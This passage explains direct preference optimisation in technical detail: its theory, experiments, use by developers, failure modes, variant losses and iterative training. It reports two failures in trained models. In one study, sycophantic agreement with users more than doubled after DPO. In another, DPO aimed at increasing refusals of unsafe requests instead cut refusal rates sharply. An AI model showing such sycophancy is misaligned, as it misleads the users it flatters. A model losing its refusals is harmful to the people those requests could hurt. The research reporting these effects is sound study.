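The weight matters a great deal in practice. Rafailov and colleagues also trained a policy with the same update but without the weight, raising the log-probability of preferred answers and lowering that of rejected ones. It failed on summarisation, where some of its summaries consisted almost entirely of the word "when". A log-probability can fall without limit, so the unweighted update never stops lowering the log-probability of rejected answers. DPO's update shrinks once the model ranks the preferred answer above the rejected one by a wide margin. However, DPO still controls only the gap between the two answers' log-probabilities, not the level of either, and several of its failures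 stem from this.

### Why the policy is "secretly a reward model"

The DPO paper is subtitled *Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model*. In one sense this is true by definition, since any policy and reference model together give every answer an implicit reward. The stronger claim is that for any reward function that might lie behind people's preferences, there is a policy whose implicit reward represents it.

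This can't be literally true of every reward function. In the three-answer example the rewards were 0, 1 and 0, while the implicit rewards of the optimal policy at beta 1 are −0.42, 0.58 and −0.42. But the differences between answers are the same. Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by an amount that depends only on the prompt, so 0, 1, 0 and 5, 6, 5 count as one. Such a shift leaves the Bradley–Terry probabilities unchanged, so the two functions can't be told apart from any amount of preference data. It also leaves the optimal policy unchanged, because it multiplies every answer's weight by the same factor, which the rescaling removes. The training objective doesn't depend on which function is the true one.

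The proof starts with any reward function and subtracts β log Z(x), which depends only on the prompt. The result is equivalent to the original reward and, by the rearranged formula, equals β log(π*/π_ref). So every family of equivalent rewards has a member that a policy can represent, provided that the reference model gives every answer nonzero probability. There is only one such member, because any further shift would stop the policy's probabilities from adding up to 1.

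Someone with a DPO-trained policy and its reference model can score new answers without further training, and some methods for making new preference pairs rely on this. The scores can only rank answers to the same prompt, because each prompt's scores are shifted by a different unknown amount. An answer with an implicit reward of 0.58 is therefore not necessarily better than an answer to another question with an implicit reward of 0.2.

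The theorem also concerns what a policy could represent, not what it will learn from a particular dataset. For answers unlike those in the training pairs, the implicit reward is an extrapolation, as a separate reward model's would be.

### The experiments of 2023

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models of up to six billion parameters. They did hardly any tuning, setting beta to 0.5 for summarisation and leaving it at their default of 0.1 for dialogue.

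One task was to continue the first few tokens of a film review so that the review was positive. An existing sentiment classifier served as the true reward, so the team could measure exactly how well each method optimised it. They fine-tuned GPT-2-large on film reviews, drew four continuations for each of 25,000 openings, and used the classifier to label the preferred continuation in each of the six possible pairs. Across 22 training runs, including DPO at four values of beta from 0.05 to 5, they compared the average reward with the KL divergence from the reference model. DPO reached the highest reward at every level of KL divergence, even against a version of PPO trained on the classifier's own score. Because the two methods have the same objective, PPO must have fallen well short of the optimum in these runs. This is good evidence that DPO optimises well on a small problem, but not that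 better-tuned reinforcement learning on a large model would do worse than DPO.

For summarisation, the team took a version of GPT-J already trained to summarise Reddit posts and trained it further on existing human preferences between summaries. GPT-4 then compared the new summaries with human-written ones. DPO's summaries won about 61% of the time and PPO's 57%, both at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most probable token. PPO's results got much worse as the temperature rose, while DPO's were less affected. On news articles, which neither model had trained on, DPO won 36% of comparisons with the reference summaries and PPO 26%.

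Using GPT-4 as the judge could have distorted these figures, so the team also had people compare the summaries. These human judges preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's best ones 58% of the time. GPT-4 agreed with them on 67% of those comparisons, about as often as they agreed with each other (65%). However, when the judging prompt didn't mention conciseness, GPT-4 favoured longer and more repetitive summaries than people did.

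The dialogue experiment used 170,000 conversations from Anthropic, each ending in two answers with one marked as preferred. No fine-tuned model was available to serve as the reference, so the team made one by fine-tuning Pythia-2.8B, an open model, on the preferred answers. After DPO, GPT-4 judged the model's answers to be better on average than the preferred answers in the test set. They were about as good as those obtained by generating 128 answers and keeping the one that a reward model scored highest, a method that takes far too much computation for everyday use. The task had no working PPO comparison, because the team could not get a publicly available PPO model to beat Pythia without fine-tuning. The experiment therefore supports DPO as a way to improve a chat model, but does not show whether it is better than reinforcement learning.

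### Where developers use it now

In technical reports from 2025 and 2026, DPO often appears next to reinforcement learning, with each doing a different job. The fullest record comes from Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, who describe a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI and publish the data and intermediate versions as well as the final models. Most of these models go through supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. For the 32-billion-parameter model that answers without a separate stage of reasoning, the scores after each stage were:

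| Test | Fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 (general requests) | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 |
| MATH | 74.4 | 86.6 | 93.4 |
| AIME 2025 | 8.2 | 23.3 | 57.9 |

DPO produced all of the improvement on general requests, and reinforcement learning then reversed some of it. On AIME, most of the gain came from reinforcement learning. This is roughly what one would expect if a model learns what a good response looks like from preferences and how to solve problems correctly from checked answers, though DPO clearly helped with mathematics too.

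Ettinger and colleagues also tried leaving out stages when training their 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. Its average score was 70.1 after fine-tuning alone, 72.7 with DPO added, 71.9 with reinforcement learning added, and 74.1 with both. Each score comes from a single run, so the gap between 72.7 and 71.9 means little, but the evidence that using both helps is stronger.

Mistral's small models follow a different order. *Ministral 3* (2026) describes ordinary chat models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, that are trained with supervised fine-tuning and then an online form of DPO. The reasoning models are trained with fine-tuning, then GRPO, then online DPO to improve their conversation. "Online" means that the current policy generates both answers in each pair during training, and a reward model ranks them. This loses much of DPO's original simplicity because it brings back sampling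 and the reward model, but it trains the policy on mistakes that it currently makes. One such mistake was getting stuck in an endless loop, so the developers automatically marked looping answers as the losers. They found that online DPO matched human preferences significantly better than offline DPO. *Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium Technical Report* (2026), on a model that handles images as well as text, also describes online DPO as an extra alignment step, after which endless generations fell to 3.8%.

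Other developers still use the offline version. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) describes a preliminary chat model whose training ends with DPO on the Olmo 3 pairs. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes DPO on the pairs made for Olmo 3's reasoning model. Instella-MoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its sub-networks. The first DPO run converged but made the model less accurate, although the same recipe had not done this to a model without experts. The developers suspected the mechanisms that spread tokens evenly among the experts, which they had set up for the much higher learning rates of earlier stages. After they switched these mechanisms off, DPO improved the responses without harming the reasoning.

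Developers often skip preference tuning when a program can check every answer. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that went straight from supervised fine-tuning to reinforcement learning with a variant of GRPO. Every training prompt had a programmatic check, so the developers saw no reason to train a reward model whose errors might overwhelm the training signal. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning after pretraining, notes that preference tuning is often left out of work on checkable reasoning and on agents. In image generation, however, *Visual Generation in the New Era*, a 2026 review of ten technical reports, found that developers had settled on using DPO together with GRPO.

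All of this comes from developers who publish their recipes. It doesn't show how much the laboratories that keep theirs private rely on DPO.

### Where the preferences come from

The DPO loss does not depend on who or what decided that y_w was better. In the 2023 experiments, people labelled the pairs for summarisation and dialogue, while a classifier labelled those for film reviews. A developer could equally pair an answer that passes a check with one that fails it, or have the policy itself choose the better answer.

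Olmo 3 shows that DPO can work with pairs of answers that nobody has compared. For each of 200,000 prompts, Ettinger and colleagues took the chosen answer for their reasoning model's training from Qwen3 32B and the rejected one from the much weaker Qwen3 0.6B. The only evidence that the chosen answer was better was that a better model had written it. Fine-tuning a development version of their model on the chosen answers alone lowered its average score from 70.3 to 64.5. Training the same version on the full pairs with DPO instead raised the score to 72.9. They argue that the chosen answers were no longer good enough to be worth imitating, but that the model could still learn from how they differed from bad ones.

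The DPO-trained model also solved more AIME problems when it had up to 32 attempts at each. In the reinforcement-learning runs of Yue and colleagues, by contrast, the base models overtook the trained ones at large numbers of attempts. The likely reason is that the Olmo pairs came from outside the model, as DeepSeek-R1's written solutions did in the distillation experiment. Pairs made from the policy's own answers would not have that advantage.

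For the chat model, the team first tried a newer GPT judge and stronger models to write the answers, but the results were worse than with their older dataset. They suspect that the answers had all become good, which left little difference between the chosen and the rejected one. The pairs became useful when the team made sure that weak models contributed answers to every prompt and always used the worst answer as the rejected one.

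The label doesn't have to be all or nothing either. The Ministral developers weight each answer by the probability that the reward model gives it of being the better one. In the simplest form of such a loss, with m for the gap between the two implicit rewards and p for that probability,

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,p \log \sigma(m) - (1-p)\log \sigma(-m)$$

The loss is lowest when the modelled preference equals p. If the reward model gives p as 55%, the target gap is only 0.2, and at 95% it is 2.9. The pair in the worked example has a gap of 0.3, so with p at 55% training would narrow it slightly. An ordinary DPO label sets no target, because the loss keeps falling as the gap widens.

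Preference pairs can also teach a model behaviour that nobody intended. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) measured how often the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model showed sycophantic agreement, or agreeing with the user for the sake of it, over the course of its training. The rate more than doubled after DPO, and reinforcement learning did not bring it back down. Training only on the pairs labelled by the GPT judge led to a lower rate than training only on the pairs that contrasted a large model's response with a small model's.

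Direct preference optimisation treats a wrong label in the same way as a right one. If someone had labelled the pair in the worked example the wrong way round, the implicit rewards would still be 0.2 for the better answer and −0.1 for the worse one, but the modelled preference for the labelled winner would be 43%, the loss would be 0.85 and the gradient weight would be 0.57. Training would push the policy towards the worse answer, and harder than it had pushed towards the better one, because the implicit rewards already ranked the better answer higher.

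## Where direct preference optimisation fails, and the repairs

### Both answers can become less likely

The DPO loss can fall even when the better answer becomes less likely, because it depends only on how far the gap between the two answers' log-probabilities has widened since the reference model. In the worked example, the reference log-probabilities were −42 for the better answer and −44 for the worse one, and beta was 0.1. Suppose training instead lowers both, to −45 and −54. The implicit rewards are then −0.3 and −1.0, the difference is 0.7, and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.40. This is lower than the 0.55 in the original example, where the better answer gained probability, but the policy is now about 20 times less likely than the reference model to write the better answer.

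In direct preference optimisation, the probability of preferred answers can fall even while the loss is falling. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this likelihood displacement. Because probabilities add up to 1, other answers must become more likely. The displacement is benign if those answers are just as good, such as the same word without its capital letter, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

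A single training pair was enough to produce both kinds. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to reply with one token to say whether it agreed. After a short round of fine-tuning, Razin and colleagues ran DPO on one prompt, with one token marked as better and another as worse. These are averages over ten runs, at the point where the preferred token had fallen furthest:

| Model | Better | Worse | Probability of the better token | Notable tokens that gained |
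|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Other spellings of "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | "No" after a space, but also "Yes" |

The cause is how a model scores tokens. It stores a vector for each token in its vocabulary and computes another from the text so far. A token's score is the inner product of the two, and a higher score means a higher probability. When each response in a pair is a single token, DPO moves the text's vector in the direction of the better token's vector minus the worse token's. The subtraction cancels whatever the two vectors share, so if the tokens mean nearly the same thing, the remaining direction may have little to do with that meaning.

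Take an invented model whose vectors have two entries, one for how negative a word is and one for how emphatic. "No" minus "Never" is (−1, −1), and one step in that direction has these effects:

| Token | Vector | Change in score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | (2, 0) | −2 | 0.85 | 0.24 |
| Never | (3, 1) | −4 | 0.10 | below 0.01 |
| Yes | (−2, 0) | +2 | 0.05 | 0.76 |

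The loss has improved because "No" is now 63 times as probable as "Never", up from 8.5 times. But because "Never" was the more negative word, moving away from it has made "Yes" the most likely answer.

For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derive a similar result about the vectors that the model computes at each token. The more the two answers' vectors point the same way, the more probability the better answer tends to lose. They turn this into a score for each pair, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES). With H_w for the sum of the vectors over the better answer and H_l for the sum over the worse one,

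$$\mathrm{CHES} = H_w \cdot H_l - \lVert H_w \rVert^2$$

They ranked the pairs in a public preference dataset by this score and ran DPO separately on groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. The higher a group's score, the more probability its preferred answers lost, and in the lowest-scoring group they gained probability. The edit distance between the two answers, a more obvious measure of similarity, did not predict these changes.

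The damage was worst when the team tried to make two chat models refuse more unsafe requests. Each model wrote two answers per request, a judge model marked refusals as better than non-refusals, and a reward model broke ties. Since the models already refused most of the time, more than 70% of the requests produced two refusals. DPO then cut the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on these requests from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%. Refusal rates on held-out requests dropped by similar amounts. The training aimed only to increase refusals, so a trade-off with helpfulness can't explain the drop.

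The proposed repair is to filter the data. Razin and colleagues adjusted the score for length, because the unadjusted score tends to be high when the worse answer is longer, and kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores. Low-scoring pairs tended to contain one refusal and one non-refusal. DPO on these pairs raised the refusal rates, and by more than training on all the pairs with an extra loss term for imitating the better answer. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but refusals fell when more were kept. The filter discards at least 85% of the data, so it makes sense only where pairs are easy to obtain. Ordinary chat training may not need it. DPO usually improves chat models, which suggests that most displacement there is benign.

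Another repair keeps every pair but changes how strongly training affects each token. A rejected answer may share correct arithmetic with the preferred answer, and DPO makes that arithmetic less likely along with the mistake. *GAW-PO* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues, 2026) computes the parameter change that would make each rejected token more likely and compares it with the change that would make preferred answers more likely. The more closely the two agree, the less weight the token gets in the loss. All the weights lie between 0.27 and 0.73, so the method also weakens training against rejected answers as a whole. If every weight were 0.5, the pair in which both answers become less likely would have a loss of 0.60 instead of 0.40.

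On a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, the weighted version of DPO raised the average over 11 benchmarks by 0.97 points compared with standard DPO. The best rival method gained about 0.3. The difference was larger at low values of beta, where standard DPO got sharply worse while the weighted version kept improving.

### When the policy cannot represent the reward

The proof that DPO and the two-stage pipeline share an optimum assumes that the policy can give every answer to every prompt any probability. A real model has far fewer parameters than there are prompts and answers, so changing the probability of one answer changes others too. Statisticians call a model misspecified when it can't represent whatever produced the data. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) proves that when no setting of the parameters produces the true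 reward, DPO settles on the implicit reward whose predicted preferences are closest to the real ones, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the dataset.

Their example has one prompt and three answers, labelled good, best and poor here, with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single parameter θ and gives the answers probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^−θ and 1. At the starting value, θ = 0, all three are equally likely. Raising θ makes the good answer more likely and the best one less likely, and lowering it does the opposite. No value of θ makes both more likely than the poor answer.

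Suppose nearly all the preference pairs compare the good answer with the poor one. The good answer's reward is higher by 1, so people choose it 73% of the time. At beta 1, DPO matches that figure by setting θ to 1, which makes the best answer the least likely of the three. If nearly all the pairs compare good with best, DPO sets θ to −0.5 instead. A separate reward model could learn all three rewards from the same data if every pair appeared often enough. Maximising the KL-penalised objective would then give a θ of about −1.

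| | θ | Good | Best | Poor | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
| DPO, mostly good–poor pairs | 1 | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 1.85 |
| DPO, mostly good–best pairs | −0.5 | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 2.20 |
| Two stages, correct reward model | about −1 | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 2.42 |

The example assumes unlimited data, choices that follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, and perfect minimisation of the loss, so noise does not cause the failure. The failure is also worse than displacement, in which the gap between the two answers still moves in the right direction. However, the example's policy has only one parameter, which makes it far simpler than a language model. The proof shows that DPO can reverse a preference and lower the average reward, but it does not show how often this happens in practice.

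AuxDPO, the repair that Gopalan and colleagues propose, gives every answer in the dataset an adjustable number δ. The loss adds δ to the answer's implicit reward during training, but the finished policy doesn't use it. Without a constraint, these numbers could fit all the preferences by themselves, and the policy would learn nothing. A penalty therefore restricts them to adjustments the policy could not make itself. It keeps the average of δ times the gradient of the answer's log-probability close to zero, with the gradient taken at the reference model.

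In the example, that gradient is 1 for the good answer, −1 for the best and 0 for the poor, so δ must be equal for the good and best answers. Only θ can then account for the difference between those two, while δ accounts for their differences from the poor answer. At beta 1, this gives θ = −0.5 regardless of how often each pair appears in the dataset, as long as every pair appears. θ doesn't reach −1 because AuxDPO relies on an approximation that becomes accurate only at large beta, where the policy barely moves.

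In their main test, the team trained Llama 3.1 8B on general preference data and measured its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions with up to ten options each. DPO raised accuracy from 25.4% to 27.1%, and AuxDPO raised it to 39.3%. When they trained on MMLU-Pro questions directly, DPO scored 46.6% and AuxDPO scored 52.0%. AuxDPO's 12-point lead over DPO on the same general preference data is surprisingly large and needs independent replication. The comparison also has no two-stage run, so we can't tell whether AuxDPO reaches the policy it was designed to reach.

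### Preferences that run in circles

Even a policy of unlimited size can't fit some preferences, because the Bradley–Terry formula gives every answer a single reward. Suppose that a third of annotators rank three answers in the order A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Each annotator is consistent, but two thirds of the group prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. To fit these preferences, A's reward would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's, which is impossible.

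Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, give an exact condition for when rewards exist. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the log-odds of a preference (the logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing) equal the difference between the two rewards. Around any three answers, the differences cancel:

$$(r_A - r_B) + (r_B - r_C) + (r_C - r_A) = 0$$

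In the example, each log-odds is log 2, or 0.69, so the three add up to 2.08. Wills and colleagues use a measure called triangle-curl, which is the square of this sum averaged over randomly drawn triples of answers. It is zero exactly when some reward function reproduces the preferences.

Preferences can fail this condition without going in a circle. If 73% of people prefer A to B and 73% prefer B to C, the formula requires that 88% prefer A to C. If only 73% do, majority preferences still rank A first and C last, but no rewards fit all three percentages.

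If the triangle-curl is above zero, the DPO loss has a lower limit that a bigger network can't reduce. The proof assumes that scores are bounded and that preferences are not too close to unanimous. In the circular example, with equal numbers of each pair, DPO minimises its loss by giving all three answers the same implicit reward. The loss is then 0.69, compared with 0.64 for predicting each pair separately. The policy stays at the reference model, which seems reasonable when the answers are tied. Leaving out a comparison does more harm. If the dataset has no pairs of C and A, DPO can fit the other two comparisons exactly, but it then predicts that 80% of people prefer A to C, when two thirds prefer C.

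Going back to a separate reward model would not help, since it normally relies on the same formula. Wills and colleagues leave it to future work to build preference models that can represent circular preferences and to find a way to estimate triangle-curl from real data.

### What IPO, KTO and SimPO change

Many variants of DPO keep the reference model and the preference pairs but replace the loss. Identity preference optimisation (IPO) deals with pairs on which everyone agrees. If people always prefer one answer, DPO keeps widening the gap forever, whatever the value of beta. IPO sets a finite target instead. Write h for the log ratio of the better answer minus that of the worse one, before multiplying by beta:

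$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \left(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

At beta 0.1 the target is 5, and a gap of 7 gives the same loss as a gap of 3. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also describes IPO as more resistant to wrong labels because a mislabelled pair has bounded influence. This is only partly right. The wrong target is finite, but the gradient of the squared loss grows with a pair's distance from its target, while the weight in DPO's gradient never exceeds 1.

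Sequence likelihood calibration, a method from the same period as DPO, already had a finite target. Liu and colleagues describe its ranking loss as dropping to zero once the gap reaches a set margin. The method also had a term for imitating a good answer, which became one of the standard repairs for displacement.

Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) deals with a shortage of pairs. It needs only single answers marked good or bad, such as the thumbs-up and thumbs-down that users give a chatbot. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026) lists the parts of its loss: the implicit reward r̂, a reference point z₀ based on the policy's KL divergence, and separate weights for good and bad answers. With both weights at 1, the loss is

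$$1 - \sigma(\hat r - z_0)\ \text{ for a good answer,} \qquad 1 - \sigma(z_0 - \hat r)\ \text{ for a bad one}$$

Since KTO scores each answer by itself, a good answer that loses probability now costs something. It does not follow that KTO prevents displacement. The table applies the three losses to the pair from the worked example, with the reference point at zero and the two KTO terms added together:

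| Loss | Start of training | Better answer up, worse down | Both down |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| IPO | 25 | 4 | 4 |
| KTO | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.84 |

None of them favours the outcome in which the better answer becomes more likely. IPO scores the two outcomes equally. Razin and colleagues observed displacement with IPO but did not test KTO.

Simple preference optimisation (SimPO) removes the reference model. Wills and colleagues point out that DPO can rank a pair correctly while the policy still finds the worse answer more likely. Suppose the reference log-probabilities are −50 for the better answer and −44 for the worse one, and training changes them to −48 and −45. The implicit rewards now favour the better answer, but the policy is still 20 times as likely to write the worse one. SimPO compares the policy's own log-probabilities, divides each by the answer's length in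 tokens so that long answers are not at a disadvantage, and requires a margin γ:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

Dropping the reference model saves memory, but the loss no longer ties the policy to its starting point. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025), which promotes a rival method, warns that SimPO cannot safely be trained to convergence.

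### Do the new losses help?

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) made the most careful comparison, in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, and found little difference between the methods. They tuned each method separately, trying at least six values of beta and four learning rates. When a 3-billion-parameter Llama model summarised Reddit posts, a GPT-4 judge preferred its summaries to the reference summaries 91.2% of the time with DPO, 91.4% with IPO and 91.6% with SimPO. On ArenaHard, a test with difficult chat requests, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 19.0% with DPO, 19.1% with IPO and 21.5% with SimPO, and the confidence intervals overlap.

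A bigger difference appeared between losses that compare two answers and losses that push each answer up or down by itself. Models trained with the second kind scored between 13.5% and 17.3% on ArenaHard. Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that such losses waste some of the model's capacity on raising or lowering all the scores for a prompt together. They didn't include KTO, which also scores answers singly. If the result extends to KTO, controlling the level of each answer may mean accepting somewhat lower quality.

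Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, ran more methods with less tuning. The study trained Qwen 2.5 models on GSM8K with the same settings throughout. Accuracy at two of the sizes was:

| Method | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 31.2% | 75.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 54.4% | 76.4% |
| DPO | 49.1% | 83.9% |
| IPO | 52.2% | 81.4% |
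| KTO | 51.2% | 80.2% |
| SimPO | 38.7% | 85.8% |
| Reinforcement learning (a GRPO variant) | 58.0% | not run |

Li also trained the smaller model with DPO and 19 alternatives, five times each. After a correction for the number of comparisons, none was significantly better than DPO, and only SimPO was significantly worse. SimPO's settings probably explain its poor result. With beta at 0.1 and a margin of 0.5, the average log-probability per token would have to differ by 5 between the two answers to meet the margin, which means an average factor of about 150 in probability per token. SimPO's first place at 7 billion parameters is hard to interpret for the same reason. Li attributes part of that result to formatting, because SimPO's answers were unusually easy for the grading program to read.

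A new loss is worth trying when a developer can see the specific failure it addresses, such as preferred answers becoming less probable during training. Otherwise, the developer has little reason to expect that switching will produce a better model.

### Direct preference optimisation against reinforcement learning

In Li's experiments, reinforcement learning beat DPO by 8.9 points at 1.5 billion parameters. But on MATH, the harder problem set, it came fourth of five methods, and all five were within 0.54 points of each other. Li did not run reinforcement learning on the 3- and 7-billion-parameter models, and the ranking of the other methods changed completely between the smallest and the largest size.

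The 8.9 points also reflect differences in both the loss and the training data, because the GRPO variant wrote new answers throughout training while DPO used a fixed set of pairs. DPO can train on new answers too, so the result is better evidence for training on new answers than for reinforcement learning itself. The 2023 experiments don't settle the question either, because PPO fell well short of the optimum in them.

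These comparisons support using reinforcement learning where a program can check the answers and the model can keep training on new answers it generates. They do not show which method makes better use of a fixed set of human preferences. In the theory of Gopalan and colleagues, the two-stage pipeline has an advantage if its reward model learns the true rewards, but a reward model trained on the same pairs also has to extrapolate to answers that nobody compared.

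## Making new preference pairs from the model's own answers

DPO on a fixed dataset eventually runs out of useful pairs. Every pair compares two answers written before training began, and as the policy changes, it stops writing answers like those. Each pair also contributes less to the gradient as the policy learns to rank its two answers correctly. The policy makes new mistakes that no pair covers, and training affects those only by extrapolation from the old pairs.

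In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of continuing to train on old pairs. They took Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter chat model already trained with DPO, and trained it for two more rounds on about 10,000 pairs from the same dataset. Their main measure was the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, which is how often a GPT-4 judge prefers the model's answers to GPT-4's own, after a statistical correction for length. Zephyr's win rate rose from 12.7% to 13.4% in the first round, then fell to 5.0% in the second. The win rate of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model rose from 18.2% to 21.0%.

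Zephyr still fell to 4.6% when the latest policy was made the new reference model. Changing the reference model resets every implicit reward to zero, so the old pairs regain their initial weight in the gradient and push the policy further in the direction it has already moved.

### Iterative and online training

The usual remedy is iterative DPO, which makes new pairs from the policy's own answers:

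1. The current policy writes several answers to each prompt.
2. A reward function scores them.
3. A program pairs a high-scoring answer with a low-scoring one, and drops prompts whose answers all have the same score.
4. DPO trains the policy on these pairs.
5. The trained policy replaces the old one, and the loop starts again.

Online DPO, which the Ministral developers used, makes new pairs continually instead of once per round, as iterative DPO does. Iterative DPO is easier to run because generation and training can alternate on the same hardware.

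A second round also adds data, which might explain any gain. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) tested this on GSM8K in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*. One round took their model to 73.1%. Doubling the number of pairs in that round gave 74.8%, while a second round with pairs from the updated model gave 78.0%. In a similar experiment in *AIPO* (2024), splitting a fixed amount of data into more rounds improved the results but also made the model exploit length much more.

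### How many answers, which pair, which reference

With an answer key, a prompt yields a pair only if the sampled answers include a right one and a wrong one. If the model solves a problem with probability p, then N answers contain both kinds with probability

$$1 - p^N - (1-p)^N$$

When a model solves a problem 2% of the time, the chance of drawing at least one correct and one incorrect answer is 15% with 8 answers and 45% with 30. When it solves the problem 95% of the time, the chance is 34% with 8 answers and 79% with 30. Drawing more answers therefore helps with both very hard and very easy problems. *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula* (2026) found that more answers per question consistently improved results in its GSM8K experiments.

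The formula also explains why the supply of pairs shrinks as the model improves. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, Pang and colleagues drew 30 answers per question and got about 20,000 pairs in the first round, 11,000 in the second and 5,000 in the third. The number fell because the model gave too few wrong answers, so they raised the sampling temperature from 0.8 to 1.3 in later rounds to get more.

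How right answers are paired with wrong ones seems to matter less. In *Enhancing LLM Reasoning with Iterative DPO*, Tu, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared several pairing rules for a single round with Qwen2.5-7B, which averaged 56.7 on four maths tests before training. Pairing a random right answer with a random wrong one raised the average to 63.0. Pairing the answers that a reward model scored highest and lowest gave 62.2 when the model scored whole answers and 62.8 when it scored separate steps. The best result, 64.0, came from using wrong answers that the reward model had overrated as the rejected answers. The starting model made a much bigger difference. Llama 3.1 8B started at 25.4, and no rule took it above 26.5.

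Most versions use the previous round's policy as the reference model, so the KL penalty doesn't limit the total drift across rounds. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) instead makes the reference model by merging the models from earlier rounds. With ordinary iterative DPO, the length-controlled win rate against GPT-4.1-nano peaked at 28.7% in the second round and fell to 23.4% in the third. The third-round win rate was 31.6% when the reference was a simple average of the earlier models, and 38.8% when it was an average with learned weights. This suggests that drift causes at least part of the decline in later rounds.

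### Pairs from a known answer

An answer key gives the cleanest pairs, because the winner has the right final answer and the loser doesn't. Pang and colleagues trained Llama-2-70B-Chat this way on the 7,500 training problems of GSM8K, with up to ten pairs per problem. They included each problem's human-written solution among the winners, so that they could also make pairs for problems the model never solved.

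They found that the ordinary DPO loss was not enough, and added a term for the likelihood of the winning answer:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} - \alpha\,\frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{|y_w|}$$

The length |y_w| is in tokens, and α is set to 1. The new term is the supervised fine-tuning loss on the better answer. It penalises likelihood displacement, in which both answers lose probability. In the earlier worked example, the DPO loss was 0.55 when the better answer's log-probability rose to −40 and 0.40 when it fell to −45 along with the worse answer's. If the better answer has 20 tokens, the new term adds 2.00 in the first case and 2.25 in the second. The total loss is then lower when the better answer gains probability, at 2.55 compared with 2.65. If the better answer has more than about 33 tokens, displacement again gives the lower loss, because the new term is divided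 by the length.

In experiments on GSM8K, plain DPO lowered the probability of the winning solutions during training, but adding the extra term was enough to raise it.

| Training of Llama-2-70B-Chat | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 12.5% |
| Fine-tuning on the winning solutions | 65.2% | 16.8% |
| DPO, one round | 61.8% | 12.4% |
| DPO with the likelihood term, one round | 73.1% | 17.7% |
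| The same, after the last round | 81.6% | 20.8% |

Fine-tuning on the winning solutions alone also fell short. It raised the probability of the losing solutions almost as much, because both came from the same model and were similar.

The scores themselves are out of date. The Qwen model in Li's 2026 experiments has a tenth of the parameters, but it scored higher on GSM8K before any further training than this model did after a full round. The gaps between the rows are still informative because every row starts from the same model.

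Tu and colleagues asked whether the same kind of loop could replace reinforcement learning. They ran six rounds of DPO on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with right and wrong answers to 8,000 MATH problems and no likelihood term. They compared the result with two models that other teams had trained by reinforcement learning, from the same starting model and on the same amount of data:

| Method | Average on five maths tests | Hardware |
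|---|---|---|
| No further training | 32.0 | none |
| Iterative DPO | 48.2 | 4 A800 GPUs for about a day |
| PURE-VR (reinforcement learning) | 47.7 | 8 A100 GPUs for a day |
| SimpleRL-Zero (reinforcement learning) | 48.8 | 32 H100 GPUs for a day and a half |

That is about 4 GPU-days, compared with 8 and 48, and the H100 is the fastest of the three chips. The scores are effectively tied. One of the five tests, AIME 2024, has 30 problems, so one more correct answer there would raise the average by 0.67, more than the gap between 48.2 and 48.8.

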